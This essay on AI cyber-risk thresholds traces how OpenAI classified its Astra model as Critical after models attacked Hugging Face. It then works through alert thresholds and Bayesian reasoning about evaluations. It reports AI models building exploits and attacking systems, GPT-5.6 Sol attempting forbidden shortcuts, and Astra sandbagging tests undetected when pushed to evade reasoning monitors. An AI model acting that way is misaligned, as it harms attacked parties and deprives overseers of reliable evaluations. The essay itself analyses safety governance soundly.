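Critical is the level above High in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A model reaches it in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and build, without human help, working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" against many well-defended critical systems in real use. (A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about.) The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

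After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, several safety experts told Nolan that the models seemed to have reached this level. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project thought a plain reading of the definition supported this view, but acknowledged that the phrase "all severity levels" was open to dispute because it might require more serious flaws than the models had exploited. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's question about the classification. In August it wrote that it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, as High.

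The classification mattered because OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. The question soon came up again with Astra, a different model that had no part in the attack. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) resolved the question 25 days later.

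| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's conclusion about Astra | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | It "cannot rule out" Critical | Paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and monitored its use in all agents |
| 18 August | It may be Critical | Reported a two-week pause in some training, kept its largest planned run on hold, and announced a revision of the framework |
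| 28 August | No new conclusion | Restarted the large training run |
| 1 September | It is Critical | Judged the safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | It is Critical | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra, with limited access to its most advanced cyber abilities |

OpenAI used all four options in under a month. It tested more and took precautions in August, then released the model in September with restrictions and monitoring.

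OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) provides the further evidence. Staff gave Astra a goal, source code and standard tools, and supervised it without offering ideas. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a widely used browser. Experts then found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also broke the security of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

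The security lab Irregular got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of the lab's 226 challenges with real software and hardware, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

OpenAI's reading of these results is more convincing, because Irregular's successes included previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But the definition still required judgement. A company that wanted a different answer could have argued from the same results that Astra was below Critical, since two in-house targets are hardly "many" and the hardest targets were not breached.

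A later test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) strengthens the case. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) used a company-style network that had passed a security design review and had no deliberately planted way in. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards. GPT-6.2 Astra, the version released in November, completed all 12 tests, and GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an unrelated fault stopped the last one, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol completed none. If the tests count as repeated attempts, the 95% intervals are roughly 76% to 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0% to 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an unusually clear separation. The test bears mainly on the second condition, because success on one network is weak evidence about "many" systems.

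The timing of the determination is somewhat suspicious. OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical and that the safeguards were sufficient on the same day, so its promise to halt development never visibly took effect. Four days earlier, it had restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra. The tests may have taken that long, and OpenAI did pause a good deal of work in the meantime. But outsiders can't tell whether the evidence would have supported the determination sooner. A framework could remove this doubt by applying a level's requirements from the day the developer can no longer rule that level out.

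Uncertainty remained after the determination. OpenAI relies partly on monitoring Astra's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but found that Astra could underperform on tests undetected when testers pushed it to evade the monitors. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, Astra attempted no forbidden shortcuts, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had attempted them 56% of the time. OpenAI later added to the card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

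### What has happened to the thresholds

By early December, no finished version of OpenAI's new framework was publicly known. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that most of the existing framework dated from 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, still uses the High and Critical levels.

OpenAI has been adding requirements that apply before anyone knows a model's level. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI says it is working on a framework to codify this. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out safeguards for research, internal use and public release in turn. This is a sensible response to an attack that took place during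 testing, since a safeguard that depends on a model's classification can't protect anyone until the developer has classified the model.

The company's proposal for thresholds shared across the industry leaves more unspecified, including where the first threshold would be and how a company would pass the safety check. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the proposal would use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests to judge when a model has reached a threshold. Perplexity is attractive because developers can measure it without elicitation, but it is only distantly related to any particular harm.

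### Set an alert below the threshold

If OpenAI had waited for proof, it would have had to build its safeguards after learning that it needed them. An early-warning threshold gives a developer time to prepare. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" on tests for its critical capability levels to flag when a model might reach a level before the next round of testing. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyber attacks but not the critical capability level, and the company responded by planning more frequent tests and speeding up work on safeguards.

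The distance between the alert and the threshold is a safety margin, and a developer can calculate it. Suppose the threshold is a 15% success rate. The developer expects the rate to grow by half before the next test, and thinks attackers with better prompts and tools could raise it by another quarter. The alert should then be at

15% / (1.5 × 1.25) = 8%.

The developer also has to decide which number to compare with the alert threshold. The model that solved 3 of 40 tasks and the one that solved 30 of 400 both scored 7.5%, just under 8%, but they can trigger different responses depending on the rule.

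| Number compared with 8% and 15% | 3 of 40 (interval 2.6% to 19.9%) | 30 of 400 (interval 5.3% to 10.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| The score itself | Nothing | Nothing |
| Upper end of the interval | The alert and the threshold's safeguards | The alert only |
| Lower end of the interval | Nothing | Nothing |

The approach in the middle row makes the best use of the evidence. With 400 tasks, the developer has shown that the model is below the threshold, so it can release the model without the extra safeguards. But it hasn't shown that the model is below the alert level, so it should start building those safeguards. With 40 tasks, the developer hasn't shown that the model is below either level.

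That rule is hard to meet with a small test. A model that failed every task on the forty-task test would still have an interval reaching 8.8%, so no score on that test could clear the alert. With 400 tasks, the model would have to solve 21 or fewer to clear it.

A developer that can't run a larger test could compare the score itself with the alert level and accept more errors. Four solved tasks out of forty would then trigger the alert. A model with a true rate of exactly 15% would trigger it 87% of the time, although it would score 15% or more only 57% of the time. The alert would also go off falsely for about 14% of models whose true rate is 5%.

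False alarms are tolerable as long as an alert leads only to preparation and further tests. If an alert triggered the full safeguards, it would be a lower threshold, and the company would have the same reasons to avoid declaring that a model had crossed it.

### When 2.1% meets a 2% cut-off

The decision can be close even when the evidence is strong. The committee that started with a 30% probability that the model had the capability ended at 2.1% after the model passed a test with a 95% detection rate. That is just above the 2% cut-off that applies when missing the capability is 50 times as bad as adding a needless safeguard.

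Combining the two earlier formulas shows how close it is. Let p be the estimate before the test, d the detection rate, and R the number of times worse a miss is than a needless safeguard. If the test has no false positives and the model passes, the safeguards are worth applying when

p / (1 − p) × (1 − d) × R > 1.

In this case the product is 0.43 × 0.05 × 50, or about 1.07. Lowering any one factor by 7% reverses the decision.

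| Change in the assumptions | Product | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.07 | Apply the safeguards |
| The estimate before the test is 28%, not 30% | 0.97 | Leave them off |
| The detection rate is 96%, not 95% | 0.86 | Leave them off |
| A miss is 45 times as bad, not 50 | 0.96 | Leave them off |
| The safeguards would stop only half of the attacks | 0.54 | Leave them off |
| A capable model has a 5% chance of hiding its ability | 2.09 | Apply the safeguards |

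Nobody can estimate any of these factors to within 7%. A committee member who wanted the safeguards off could get that result by slightly revising one number, and nobody could show that the revision was wrong. This is the best reason to write the numbers down before the test.

If the committee's numbers are roughly right, choosing wrongly between applying the safeguards and leaving them off does little harm on average. If the loss from a needless safeguard is set at 1, the expected loss is 0.98 with the safeguards and 1.05 without them.

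Another test is also worth the most when the decision is close. Suppose a second test has a detection rate of only 60% but looks for the capability in a different way, so its errors are independent of the first test's. If the model passes again, the probability that it has the capability falls to 0.85%, and the committee can leave the safeguards off. If the test finds the capability, the committee applies them. Averaged over both results, the expected cost drops from 0.98 to 0.42. If a needless safeguard would cost $10 million, the second test is worth up to $5.6 million, less the cost of any delay.

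People disagree about R by far more than 7%, which is the bigger problem. One way to decide despite this is to choose the option with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is how much more an option costs than the best option would have. Suppose committee members put R anywhere from 5 to 1,000. If the true figure is 5, applying the safeguards costs 0.87 more than leaving them off. If it is 1,000, leaving them off costs 20 more than applying them. The rule therefore favours the safeguards. Its weakness is that the most extreme estimate largely determines the result, so anyone can tip the decision towards safeguards by imagining a worse disaster.

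### Bayesian networks

In practice, committees have more than one test to consider, and the pieces of evidence often share a weakness. A Bayesian network is a diagram that tracks how the evidence is related. Each uncertain fact, such as whether a model has a capability, is a node with a probability for each possible state. Arrows show which facts influence which others. When someone enters a new result, software updates every connected probability.

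Suppose, for example, that there is a 30% chance that a model has a dangerous capability and a 30% chance that the testers' elicitation is poor. Each of two tests has an 80% chance of detecting the capability if elicitation is good and a 10% chance if it is poor, and neither test produces false positives. The model passes both tests.

Someone who treated the tests as independent would use the average detection rate of 59% twice and conclude that a 6.7% chance remained. In the network, the elicitation node has an arrow to both tests, because the same team ran them. If the elicitation was poor, both tests probably missed. The right answer is

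0.3 × (0.7 × 0.2² + 0.3 × 0.9²) / [0.3 × (0.7 × 0.2² + 0.3 × 0.9²) + 0.7] ≈ 10.4%.

The network also raises the probability of poor elicitation from 30% to 36%, because two passes are a little more likely when elicitation is poor.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose using such networks to set and check cyber thresholds. They criticize developers for treating every model above a threshold as risky and every model below it as safe. They also object to undefined terms, such as the "sufficient uplift" in Google's cyber threshold. They would break each threshold into measurable parts, such as the attacker's skill and the quality of the attack code a model writes, and connect those parts to the harm. Some developers already have suitable numbers. The coding company Magic, for example, refers to at least a tenfold cut in the cost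 of finding new flaws or breaking critical infrastructure.

The proposal lets reviewers see each assumption, change it, and find out whether the conclusion depends on it, which they can't do with a committee's overall impression. A developer can also see a model's risk approaching the limit before it crosses. But Jackson and colleagues illustrate the method with a case study of phishing, in which attackers trick people into giving up passwords or money, and they expect early networks to answer fairly narrow questions.

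The main difficulty is estimating the probabilities. Data on AI-enabled attacks are scarce, so many of the probabilities have to come from expert judgment. In the example above, the 30% chance of poor elicitation is a guess. A guess of 10% would leave a 4.8% probability that the model has the capability, and a guess of 50% would leave 15.4%. A committee that considered a miss ten times as bad as a needless safeguard would have a cut-off of about 9%, so changing the guess from 10% to 50% would be enough to make it require safeguards.

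Jackson and colleagues suggest giving an expert's estimate a weight based on the expert's confidence, as if it came from a sample of a certain size. New data can then correct it:

updated estimate = (weight × guess + cases observed) / (weight + cases checked)

Suppose the developer checks ten of the team's past tests and finds poor elicitation in one. The estimate falls from 30% to 23% if the expert's guess has a weight of 20, but only to 29% if it has a weight of 200. An overconfident expert can therefore make the network barely respond to evidence, and experts' confidence may be no more reliable than their guesses. Most of the experts who forecast the wet-lab trial expected far more people to succeed than actually did.

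A network doesn't remove the yes-or-no decision either. If it estimates a 0.4% chance per year that a model contributes to a major attack, someone still has to decide whether that is too much. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that there are no widely agreed criteria for this.

### What precaution costs

Treating every model as dangerous when the evidence is inconclusive can require more computing and delay training, as OpenAI's experience with Astra suggests. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. It also paused some training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run for longer.

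The safeguards can also burden users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that they might flag legitimate activity, including work unrelated to cybersecurity and long agent tasks. In ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, a user might have to review the flagged action. For businesses whose own software connects directly to the model, the task stops.

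Most flags may well be false even if the safeguards are accurate. Suppose one task in 10,000 is malicious, and the safeguards catch 95% of malicious tasks and wrongly flag 1% of legitimate ones. In a million tasks, they would catch 95 malicious ones and flag 9,999 legitimate ones, so about 99% of the flags would be false.

Safeguards affect some of the people a company most wants to help. An engineer at the security firm Illumio told ITPro that Hugging Face's responders had been unable to use frontier models during the July attack, a problem that Daybreak Blue should fix. If safeguards slow defenders more than attackers, they can increase the harm they are meant to prevent, and that increase counts among the downsides of a needless safeguard.

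A less obvious drawback of classifying models as dangerous to be safe is that the label becomes nearly uninformative. Suppose 20 of a company's next 100 models have a dangerous capability. If the company classifies 25 models as dangerous, including all 20, a classified model has an 80% chance of having the capability. If it classifies 95, again including all 20, the chance is 21%, barely more than the 20% chance for a model picked at random. Customers and officials will reasonably start to ignore the label.

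OpenAI's biology classification shows some signs of this. OpenAI rated ChatGPT Agent High in July 2025, and 14 months later it was still treating a new model, GPT-6 Astra, as High "precautionarily". Astra scored above the cut-off on three of four tests, but OpenAI thinks two of those three may have become so easy that they no longer distinguish between models.

One of the two also depends on how OpenAI counted refusals. Astra answered 38 of 60 questions correctly (63%) and refused or only partly answered another 16. OpenAI counted those 16 as successes, which raised the score to 90%, above the 80% cut-off. This was a reasonable precaution, because the model needed only ten of the 16 to reach the cut-off and had been right on 38 of the 44 it answered fully. But a reader who saw only "High" wouldn't know that the result depended on questions the model hadn't fully answered.

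Press coverage can also omit the qualification. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) correctly reported in August that OpenAI's assessment was preliminary and that the company had not yet classified Astra as Critical. ITPro's headline said the model had passed a critical threshold. The headline turned out to be right, but nobody outside OpenAI could have known that at the time.

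Developers can avoid much of this if they label capabilities they have shown a model has separately from those they haven't ruled out, and state what evidence would remove the second label. OpenAI did part of this for biology when it wrote that further wet-lab trials might change its conclusion. For the forty-task model, the label might read: "Treated as above 15% because a score of 3 out of 40 does not rule that out; review after 150 more tasks, or by 1 March."
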